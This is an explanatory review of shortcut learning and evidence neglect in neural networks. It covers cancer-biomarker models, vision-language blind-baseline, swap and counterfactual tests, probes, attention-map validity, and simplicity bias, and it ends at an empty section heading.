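# Whether AI models can learn to use input evidence they first neglect, and what causes the neglect

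## What does it mean for a model to neglect evidence?

A machine-learning model often bases its answer on one part of its input and does not use another part that would also help. An image classifier may identify an animal from the grass around it, and a language model may answer from memory without using the document supplied with the question. A property of the input is neglected evidence if it would help with the task but changing it does not change the model's output. Such neglect is easy to miss because the part of the input that the model does use is often enough for a high score on ordinary tests.

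A recent case comes from cancer diagnosis. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Muhammad Dawood and colleagues, Nature Biomedical Engineering, March 2026) examined deep-learning models that predict a tumour's biomarkers from microscope images of stained tissue. A biomarker is a measurable property of the tumour, such as a mutation in a particular gene, that doctors use to select a treatment. Identifying it normally takes a molecular test, so a model that could do so from a routine image would save time and money. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

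Several of the models scored well overall, but biomarkers often occur together. For example, mutations in the cancer-associated gene BRAF often appear alongside microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which the cell no longer repairs certain copying errors in its DNA. A model can therefore predict a BRAF mutation fairly well by recognising MSI. To check for such shortcuts, the researchers measured accuracy separately within groups of patients who had the same status for the related biomarker. In a group with only MSI-positive tumours, for example, MSI can't help to tell patients apart. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy fell substantially within such groups. It also reports that on certain prediction tasks the models reached an accuracy of just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, a pathologist's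 rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, gave about 75%. A single rating that pathologists already record was thus enough to achieve most of the models' accuracy on those tasks. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that a model which confuses MSI with BRAF status would misguide the choice of treatment.

An earlier paper, *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* (2023), reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared six model designs on colorectal cancer, tested them on a large outside group of patients, and rated the prediction of both MSI and BRAF mutations as "clinical-grade". A 2026 review, *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, repeats that rating. Both findings can be true, because BRAF mutations and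 MSI presumably occur together in the outside group as well, so a model that infers one from the other still passes the test. MSI is also much easier to recognise than BRAF mutations. In *Assessing Genotype-Phenotype Correlations with Deep Learning in Colorectal Cancer*, a separate study that predicted many biomarkers at once, the model scored 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF on outside patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

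We cannot tell from the subgroup figures alone whether the BRAF models neglect evidence in the strict sense. A BRAF mutation may leave its own visible trace in the tissue that the models fail to use, or it may leave none, in which case the models have used the only clue available. Accuracy within the subgroups would drop either way. To distinguish such possibilities, researchers have to examine how a model gets from input to answer.

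### From input to answer

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results, called activations. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's prediction. The weights start out more or less random. During training, the network processes examples with known answers, and a loss function measures how badly its scores fit those answers. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a network that has already been trained, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

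This procedure doesn't specify which part of the input the network should use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The training data consist of pictures and labels, which don't explain what makes a bird a waterbird, and most of the waterbirds have water behind them. Each photograph therefore contains two cues, or properties that carry information about the correct answer. The bird's appearance is the core feature, the cue the task is meant to depend on. The background is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when a landbird stands in front of a lake. A model's reliance on a cue is how much its output changes when someone changes only that cue, for example by pasting the same duck onto a meadow.

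Which features count as core depends on the task the designers choose. Steinmann and colleagues point out that someone classifying habitats from the same photographs would treat the background as the relevant feature and the bird as the distraction. The training data alone may not show which features are core. *FiLoRA* (2026), which presents a fine-tuning method for controlling which features a model relies on, compared how well core features and spurious features (another name for shortcuts) separate the labels. By one measure the two differed only marginally, and in several cases the spurious features did as well or better. A second measure ranked the core features higher throughout, so the statistics provide some information about which features the designers intended the model to use, but they are a poor guide.

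Shortcuts also differ in origin. Some reflect correlations that exist in the world. Ducks live on water, so even careful photography would not remove the correlation between the two. Other shortcuts come from how a dataset was assembled. *DDB* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a large set of celebrity portraits in which most of the blond people are women with long hair. A classifier for blond hair can label many of these portraits correctly by using gender and hair length.

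### Three conditions that look alike from outside

A model's performance sometimes stays the same after a researcher removes or changes the core feature. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes an example in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays, and some models fine-tuned to detect COVID-19 performed as before. Information outside the lungs was evidently enough for that performance. However, the result is consistent with three quite different possibilities for what is happening inside the network.

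The evidence may never reach the activations from which the last layer computes its scores. Early layers may fail to extract it, or later layers may discard it. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared image classifiers trained on skewed data with ones trained on clean data, and estimated how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by discarding the core feature. The contributions were spread over the whole network, which suggests that the failure to encode evidence is often a matter of degree.

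Alternatively, the activations contain the evidence, but later layers don't use it. The usual way to check whether activations contain a property is to use a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from them. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes an experiment on pictures of clothing, each with one of ten colours added. A probe could recover the colour from the network's intermediate activations even when colour was random with respect to the type of garment. The network didn't need colour for the task in that condition, but the result still shows that a property can be easy to recover from the activations without having any bearing on the answer.

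The last possibility is that the evidence does reach the score and another cue outweighs it. Arithmetic makes this plain. Let *c* stand for the bird and *s* for the background, each +1 if it indicates a waterbird and −1 if it indicates a landbird, and let the classifier answer "waterbird" whenever the score

*f* = *a*·*c* + *b*·*s*

is positive. With weights *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, a duck on a pond scores 4. Replace the duck with a sparrow and the score drops to 2, which still yields "waterbird". The score registers the bird, but the bird never changes the answer. Whether such a model neglects the bird therefore depends on whether "output" means the score or the final answer, and experiments that record only the answer will miss the difference. A theoretical analysis in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which training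 leads to this state. If the shortcut is frequent enough and strong enough compared with the core feature, the part of the network that handles the shortcut learns faster early on and dominates the output.

These conditions require different fixes. New weights in the final layer might be enough to make the model use evidence that its activations already hold, or evidence that a stronger cue outweighs. But if the activations lack the evidence, the earlier layers have to change, because the final layer computes its output only from those activations.

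### When neglect costs nothing

A model is often right to ignore part of its input. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) observe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier should give the same answer whether a cat is on the left or the right of the picture. Harmful insensitivity is harder to spot because it may not reduce performance during training.

If the bird and background agree in every training picture, then *c* = *s* and the bird classifier's score is (*a* + *b*)·*c*. Weights of 4 and 0, 1 and 3, or 0 and 4 then produce the same score on every example, and so the same loss. The training data therefore give no reason to prefer a classifier that uses the bird over one that uses the background, and neither does a test set drawn from the same source. The difference appears only when the cues disagree. On a picture of a sparrow in front of a lake, weights of 4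 and 0 give the right answer, while weights of 0 and 4 give the wrong one. Which of these solutions training reaches depends partly on how easily the network learns each cue.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues were each enough to solve the task: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters removed the link between location and category, which showed that it had learned to use location. They add that a convolutional network, which processes every region of an image in the same way, could not have taken this shortcut, so the architecture helped determine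 which cue the network used.

The same ambiguity arises for robots that act on camera images and a written instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalises a set-up in which task A always comes with visual cue A during training, and task B with cue B. A control policy can then succeed without using the instruction. The test is to swap the cues, so that instruction A appears with cue B, and count how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue.

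Cues that always agree in training are redundant, but a complementary cue adds information even on the training data, and ignoring it raises the achievable loss by a calculable amount. For the standard classification loss, cross-entropy, the lowest average loss achievable from the shortcut *S* alone is the conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*S*), the uncertainty about the label *Y* that remains once *S* is known. With the core feature *C* as well, it is *H*(*Y*|*S*,*C*). The difference is the conditional mutual information *I*(*Y*;*C*|*S*), which is zero if *C* is redundant given *S* and positive otherwise. Suppose that there are equally many waterbirds and landbirds, that the background matches the bird in 95% of the pictures of each, and that the bird itself always determines the label. The lowest average loss is then about 0.69 with blind guessing, about 0.20 with the background alone, and zero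 with the bird. The background provides most of the reduction, but the remaining 0.20 still pushes the model to learn about birds.

That pressure can disappear without the network learning anything about birds. Steinmann and colleagues note that very large networks may memorise the training examples in which the shortcut is absent. The mismatched 5% then no longer contribute to the loss, and the network still doesn't use the core feature.

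Whether cues are redundant or complementary affects what a remedy can achieve. When they are redundant, further training on the same data puts no particular pressure on a model to shift its reliance between them; someone has to supply examples in which the cues disagree, or build a preference into the network. When they are complementary, training already rewards using both, so persistent neglect means that something in the learning process is preventing the model from learning to use both. Real data usually lie in between. BRAF mutations and MSI overlap a good deal but not completely, so a BRAF signal in the tissue, if there is one, would help with patients who have only one of the two.

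### Where the term comes from

Researchers had observed the phenomenon before it had its current name. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. In what psychologists call blocking, an animal that has linked a light with food sometimes fails to learn about a second signal that predicts the food equally well. Machine learning researchers had already described related failures as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", the latter named after a horse that appeared to answer questions but was responding to the faces of the people asking them.

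Geirhos and colleagues brought these strands together in 2020 under the name "shortcut learning". They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. In their scheme, only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data from the same source. Of the rules that pass both tests, only the intended solution still works when the data change systematically, and the rest are shortcuts.

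Later surveys keep the main idea of this definition but disagree about the details. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, apply it to large language models. They separate acquired shortcuts, which a model picks up from the worked examples in its prompt, from instinctive ones, which it learned in training. A model with an instinctive shortcut may label Bill Gates the founder of Microsoft when the input sentence only describes him visiting a building there. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, focus on the data and call a correlation spurious because it tends to change when real-world conditions shift. Their formal definition ties spuriousness to features that do not predict the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. They define a spurious correlation as a property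 of the data, and a shortcut as what occurs only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified formal definition of shortcut learning, and proposes another. Which cases count depends on the definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if during training it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but no longer does so once the model is in use. The BRAF case could meet that definition if the mutation's own trace in the tissue is too faint to show whether the mutation is present, and MSI adds information during training that no longer helps in use. The definition excludes the blond celebrity case, because hair colour alone determines the label and gender adds nothing. It also excludes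 the stars and moons case, because shape determines the answer, even though the network relied entirely on location.

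## How can we tell whether a model uses a piece of evidence?

To test whether a model uses a piece of evidence, researchers change the input and record whether the answers change, or they examine the model's internal activations. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a model may score well by using a shortcut. Many recent experiments of this kind use vision-language models, which are language models that also receive images through a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into activations. These models are convenient to test because the image and the question are separate inputs, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

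### Withholding the evidence

The simplest test is to remove the evidence from the input and score the model's answers. If this score, called the blind baseline, is above chance, the rest of the input carries some information about the answer.

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University ran this test on Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model the questions from three medical and three general benchmarks, with and without the images, and didn't hint that anything was missing. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top. On a separate set of 200 questions about images that nobody had supplied, the tested models described the non-existent image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on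 average. The researchers call such a description a mirage.

A model can answer correctly without seeing the image for several reasons. The wording of a question may give the answer away, some diagnoses are much more common than others, and the training data may have included the benchmark itself. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning the dataset's name raised accuracy, which suggests that the benchmark was in the training data. They also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had been trained on over half a million questions in the same style, so this was not a fair comparison of skill in reading X-rays, but it shows how much can be inferred from the text alone.

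These results show that a model can answer most of the questions without the image, but it may still use the image when it receives one. Correct answers in both conditions don't reveal what the answer depended on when the image was present. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

The researchers' own data contain evidence that the models do use the images. To build a stricter test, the researchers deleted every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro or Gemini-3-Pro had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, 428 questions remained, and GPT-5.1 had got all of them wrong without images. With images it got 67.1% of them right. Some answers vary at random between runs, but the images must account for most of that change. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with up to five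 options per question, GPT-5.1 with images answered only 15.4% of the remaining questions correctly, less than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The deletion had selected questions on which the text suggests a wrong answer, and the images evidently didn't often correct it.

The counts from this step also fit poorly with one of the paper's headline claims, that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) without images and 68.8% with them, so the images contributed more than half of its accuracy. The two sets of runs may have used different settings.

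The percentage of its accuracy that a model keeps without the image is misleading because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers four-option questions and scores 80% with the image and 60% without it, so it keeps 75% of its accuracy. Guessing alone would give 25%, so the model scores 55 points above chance with the image and 35 points above chance without it. It therefore keeps 35/55, or about 64%, of its above-chance accuracy. The distortion is worse with two options. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with the image and guesses at random without it still keeps 62.5% of its accuracy, even if the text contains no clue to the answer. One of the six benchmarks in the Stanford study consists entirely of yes-or-no questions.

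Correcting for chance also matters for later models. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about microscope images of tissue. The model averaged 68.1% with the images and about 47% without them, where random guessing would score 32.2%. It therefore kept 69% of its accuracy without the images, close to the range that Asadi and colleagues reported, but only about 41% of its above-chance accuracy. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a smaller medical model, scored 50.2% with the images and 40.4% without them. It kept 80% of its accuracy, which makes it appear far more dependent on the text than GPT-5.4, but it kept 46% of its above-chance accuracy, not much more than GPT-5.4 did.

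Blind scores also depend on how the model responds to the missing image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they said nothing. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they may miss many of them. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes-or-no questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, then replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three of their vision-language models then said "no" to every question they answered. These models kept between 25% and 41% of their correct answers, because "no" was the right answer to those questions. These percentages reflect the models' default answer,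 so they are little evidence of what the models do with a real X-ray.

### Shuffling a cue across examples

One way around this problem is to give the model a complete input in which one part comes from another example. Each part is still realistic, but the parts are no longer related. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general test and applied it to 15 models on ten datasets. The models, such as BERT, T5 and GPT-3, are now old, but the study is still useful because it compared what the data would allow a model to do with what the models did.

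Its main example is natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had trained models on the hypotheses alone and found that they beat guessing, partly because the people who wrote the hypotheses used words like "no" more often in contradictions. Elazar and colleagues repeated this on MNLI, a large dataset of such pairs. Their best hypothesis-only model reached 61.66%, while always giving the most common label would have scored 35.4%. MNLI therefore contains a strong shortcut. However, this score doesn't show whether a model trained on both sentences takes the shortcut, because that is a different model.

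The researchers took models trained on complete pairs and selected the cases where a model had predicted something other than "neutral". For each case, they replaced the premise five times, each time with one drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset. They call the percentage of replacements that changed the prediction "attentiveness". A random premise is almost never related to the hypothesis, so a model that uses both should change its prediction.

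On MNLI, the trained models changed only 47% to 82% of their predictions. On RTE, a smaller inference dataset with a weaker shortcut, they changed 97% to 100%. The reading comprehension datasets had shortcuts at least as strong as MNLI's, since models trained on only part of the input beat the majority answer by 32 to 71 points. Yet models trained on the complete input changed more than 95% of their predictions, so a spurious correlation in the data doesn't imply that a model relies on it. The lack of a strong shortcut was a more reliable sign that a model used the whole input. Where partial inputs gave an advantage of less than 10 points, attentiveness was nearly always close to 100%, and its lowest value was 78.7%.

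GPT-3 received worked examples in its prompt instead of training on these datasets. With no examples, it changed 92.9% of its MNLI predictions after the swap. With three examples of each label, it changed only 62.0%, even though its ordinary accuracy improved. Someone measuring only accuracy would have concluded that the examples helped and missed this drop.

Elazar and colleagues then used the same swaps to try to make the models more attentive. They added mismatched pairs labelled "neutral" to the MNLI training data and fine-tuned T5-large again. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. When they put mismatched pairs into GPT-3's prompt, attentiveness rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%. Because the researchers made the training and test pairs in the same way, T5 may have learned little more than to answer "neutral" when two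 sentences are about different subjects. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also score almost perfectly on the test by checking only how many words the two sentences share, since random pairs share few.

The test also fails if the random partner leaves the old answer correct. The researchers checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand and found that the answer should have changed in 92% to 100% of them. They left out SNLI, another inference dataset, because only 70% of its swapped pairs were neutral. Its sentences come from image captions, many of which mention a man or a woman, so two unrelated captions can seem to describe the same person and contradict each other.

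On questions about pictures, BLIP, an early vision-language model, changed 65.1% of its answers when the researchers swapped the image and 89.6% when they swapped the question. By the paper's own definition, these figures indicate that BLIP is more attentive to questions than to images, although the paper describes the reverse. Part of the gap comes from the swaps, because the original "no" was still the right answer in 4 of the 25 image swaps that the researchers checked.

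Other measures build on the same idea. Relative source variance compares how strongly each unit in a network responds to changes in each of two input sources. Video researchers shuffle frames to test whether a model uses their order.

### Setting two cues in conflict

A mismatched pair often has no meaningful answer. In a conflict test, each of two cues points to a different, definite answer, as with the sparrow in front of the lake, so the model's choice shows which cue it follows.

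Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* to test whether vision-language models answer questions about optical illusions by examining the picture or by recalling the answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles of equal size look unequal to people because large circles surround one of them and small circles surround the other. Many models correctly answer that the two are equal. They may have compared the circles, or recognised a famous picture and recalled the textbook answer. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers altered the pictures to make the textbook answer wrong, for instance by making one circle larger. They did this for 27 classic illusions and tested 15 models. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question such as "are they the same?" and its reverse, "are they different?"

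GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. An average over the two would have been 48%, which looks like guessing and hides the pattern completely. But the altered pictures might simply be harder, so Sun and colleagues also made a control version of each picture without the surrounding elements that cause the illusion. Here GPT-5 went from 96.55% to 52.24%. About half of the original drop therefore occurs even when there is no illusion to remember. They express the comparison as a ratio,

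*R* = |*A*(original illusion) − *A*(altered illusion)| / (|*A*(original control) − *A*(altered control)| + 0.001),

where *A* is accuracy and the small constant prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, *R* is 87.27/44.31, or 1.97, and the researchers conclude that memory overrides the picture. Claude Opus 4.1 had an *R* of about 1, which they interpret as competition between memory and perception. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an *R* of 0.13. It lost 64 points on the controls but only 8 on the illusions, where it had scored just 22% to begin with. A ratio that low indicates that the model was bad at the task in every form. It can't show that the model relies on what is in the picture.

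A more basic limit of conflict tests is that a cue can lose every conflict and still shift the score, like the bird in the duck and pond example. The balance between cues may also be easy to change. When Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its accuracy on altered size illusions rose by 64 points, so it could evidently extract the relevant information from at least some of these pictures. But its accuracy on the originals fell by 84 points. The researchers describe this as a switch between recalling and seeing, but careful comparison should give the right answer on the originals too. The instruction may just have made GPT-5 more inclined to answer "different", which would raise its accuracy on the altered pictures and lower it on the originals.

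### Changing the right answer

A counterfactual test changes one part of the input so that the correct answer changes, then checks whether the model gives the new correct answer. The altered illusions are an example, but a counterfactual test doesn't need a competing cue. This is the most direct of the tests, because a model that uses the evidence should change its answer in just this way.

The model in the earlier example scores 80% with images and 60% without. We choose 200 questions that it answers correctly and edit each image so that a different option becomes correct. In 150 cases, the model switches to the new correct answer. If it ignored the images, its answers would not change, apart from random variation. The image therefore determines the answer for about 75% of such questions (69% to 81%, allowing for sampling error), even though the model could have answered many of them without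 the image. In the other 50 cases, the model either kept its original answer, which means it neglected the change, or moved to a third option, which means it used the image but misread it.

A test also needs a comparison with changes that should not affect the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues took cases that the model had originally answered correctly and replaced each X-ray with another patient's. In some swaps, both patients had the finding in question or both lacked it, so the correct answer stayed the same, while in others only one patient had it, so the correct answer changed.

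| Model | Answers changed, same status | Answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about equally often whether or not it should have, so a test with only the opposite-status swaps would have made it look as if it used the X-ray. The first three models do use the X-ray, though they kept about half of their correct answers after a swap made those answers wrong. Removing the image would have understated this reliance for Qwen3-VL-32B, which changed only about 36% of its correct answers when it had no image.

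An average over findings can hide large differences between them. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), the systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their answers after an opposite-status swap, but on atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), most of them changed fewer than 6%. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that two of the models it tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, missed the pneumothorax (air around the lung) in all 432 X-rays that had one, and explained in fluent anatomical detail why it was absent.

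Another weakness of whole-image swaps is that two patients differ in many ways besides the finding, so a model's answers could track the label through a shortcut, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken. When Lotfinia and colleagues considered only swaps that kept this direction the same, the gap between the two kinds of swap shrank from 23–42 points to 16–34 points for the systems that used the image. The direction can therefore explain at most part of the gap, though other differences between patients could still contribute.

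To narrow this down with a more local edit, the researchers placed a black rectangle over the region where a radiologist had marked the finding, then compared the result with a same-sized rectangle at a matching position elsewhere. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 33.5% of its correct answers when the marked region was covered and 15.3% when the other region was covered. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 17.5% and 13.5%. But a low figure is hard to interpret. The audit included a simple classifier that received only image features, so its answers could depend only on the X-ray. It changed 59.5% of its correct answers after an opposite-status swap, but only 6.3% when the marked region was covered. Presumably enough evidence remained visible around the rectangle, or the classifier used signs elsewhere in the image. A black rectangle also doesn't turn a diseased lung into a healthy one, so the answer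 shouldn't necessarily change.

### Probing the activations

All of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. When an answer doesn't follow the evidence, we can't tell from them whether the network never extracted the evidence or extracted it but didn't use it. To check whether it was extracted, researchers keep the model's weights fixed and train a probe to predict some property of the evidence from the activations that many inputs produce at a given layer. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable at that layer.

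Lotfinia and colleagues built the image-only classifier in the X-ray audit this way, fitting a logistic regression for each finding to the activations of RAD-DINO, an existing X-ray encoder. The classifier scored 72.2% on the questions about whether a finding was present, compared with 57.5% for a language model that received only the text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on patients with and without the finding, was 68.5%, the highest of any system they tested. This shows that an encoder can make much of the relevant information available to a simple classifier. RAD-DINO is a separate network from the vision-language models, so finding out whether their activations contain the same information would require probing each of them directly.

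A successful probe is also weak evidence that the model uses the information, as with the colours in the clothing pictures. The probe is itself a trained classifier and can learn shortcuts. If most patients with a certain disease were X-rayed in bed, a probe for the disease may detect the bed instead. Experimenters can guard against this by testing the probe on data where the disease and the bed don't go together. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since a linear probe can miss information that the activations encode in a more complicated form. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations, for example by removing what the probe found, and check whether the model's answer changes.

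### Reading attention maps and heatmaps

Many vision-language models are transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. To compute the activations for a word of its answer, a transformer takes a weighted average over the earlier parts of the input, and the attention weight of a patch is its share of that average. Researchers often lay these weights over the picture as a heatmap. Other heatmaps use gradients, which measure how much a small change in an activation would change the output. Because neither kind requires changing the input, both take little compute and are popular, especially in medicine.

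Researchers often validate such maps by asking a doctor to rate them. For *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), which describes a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, a radiologist rated 116 heatmaps on a scale from 1 (focused on something unrelated) to 5 (centred on the disease). A high rating means that the map highlights the disease's location, but it doesn't show that the model got the location from that image, because many diseases tend to occur in the same place from patient to patient. The heart is always in roughly the same part of a chest X-ray, so a map that highlights that part for every patient would get high ratings for an enlarged heart.

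Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested whether MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 use the image they are given. According to a Russian news report, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), they compared the models' attention with regions that radiologists had marked, and then with templates showing where each finding occurs on average. In typical cases, the models' attention was no more accurate than the templates. Where MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located a finding depended on the image only in atypical cases, when the finding was far from its usual position. Accuracy on typical cases is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the image, since an attention map can be just as accurate without it. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what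 doctors see* adds that two radiologists rated MedGemma's maps above MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped better with the marked regions. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful to a doctor who also wants to examine the surrounding tissue.

Even an attention map that highlights the correct region may not show what the answer depends on. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked this by covering each of the 256 patches of an X-ray in turn and recording how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They then compared the resulting map of influential patches with the attention map. The correlation between the two was −0.10 for MedGemma-4B and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. On another set of X-rays, it was +0.06 for MedGemma. All three values are close to zero, so the attention maps give practically no guidance about which patches matter.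 They also scored gradient-based maps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers against regions that radiologists had marked. Those maps did better than shuffled ones, so the scoring method can detect a well-placed map.

In one model, LLaVA-RAD, attention to image patches had a positive correlation of 0.14 with the effect of covering them, but the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Covering patches hardly affected it, so its attention was correlated with effects close to zero. The covering method can also miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If two patches show the same evidence, covering either one changes little, and the method will rate both as unimportant.

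Attention can also stay much the same when a model's answer changes from wrong to right. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) examined pairs of medical scans in which a model answered a question incorrectly from the scan taken without a contrast agent and correctly from the scan taken with one. The share of attention on the image was closely matched between the two scans at each layer, and the attention maps were similar. This held for CT scans of the liver and MRI scans of the brain and breast.

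## Why does a model learn one cue and leave others unused?

The tests above can show which cues a trained model relies on, but not how it came to rely on them. A network learned to tell stars from moons by their location, even though shape would have worked equally well on the training images. An explanation of neglect has to cover both why the network learned location first and why it didn't learn shape afterwards.

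### The simplest cue

Many researchers attribute this pattern to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive cue. This explanation is circular if the only evidence that a cue is simple is that networks learn it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by building datasets in which they could state how simple each cue was before training.

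Each cue in the synthetic data is a single number, and a cue is simpler when fewer thresholds are needed to separate the classes. The simplest kind lies between 0.1 and 1 in positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 in negative ones, so one threshold is enough. For the more complex kinds, the classes occupy alternating bands along the number line. Separating five bands takes four thresholds, and separating seven takes six.

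One dataset contains a single-threshold cue and 49 five-band cues, each of which can predict the label perfectly on its own. Another combines one five-band cue with many seven-band cues. A third contains images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, in which a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck.

After training, they shuffled a cue's values across the test examples, which removed its connection with the label. They then scored how well the network still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On both synthetic datasets, shuffling the simplest cue reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the other cues at once left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, even with 249 complex cues and one simple one. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet50, likewise used the digit but not the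 vehicle.

The networks' raw scores also stayed practically the same when the complex cues were random. The complex cues therefore had no measurable effect, unlike the bird in the duck and pond example, which shifted the score without changing the answer. Yet the complex cues were learnable. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest cue from the synthetic data, the same kinds of network reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. GoogLeNet, one of the image classifiers, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. Two common ways of making models more robust, combining several independently trained networks and training on deliberately perturbed inputs, still produced models that were insensitive to every complex cue.

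Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each example in the theorem has *d* input numbers: a simple cue that equals the label (+1 or −1), a three-band cue that is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, and random noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network classifies new examples almost perfectly. Its weights on the simple cue are then roughly √*d* times as large as those on the three-band cue, which have barely moved from their random starting values.

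The first training step suggests why. A weight changes in proportion to the label times the input value, averaged over the examples that activate its unit. For the simple cue, this product is always 1. For the three-band cue, the examples at 0 contribute nothing, and those at −1 and +1 almost cancel out because noise mostly determines which examples activate a unit at first. A unit would receive a clear signal about the two outer bands only if it already responded to them differently. The theorem also assumes the hinge loss, which is zero once an example's score is at least 1 in the correct direction. The simple cue alone brings the scores close to that point, leaving little signal for learning the bands.

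### Predictivity and availability

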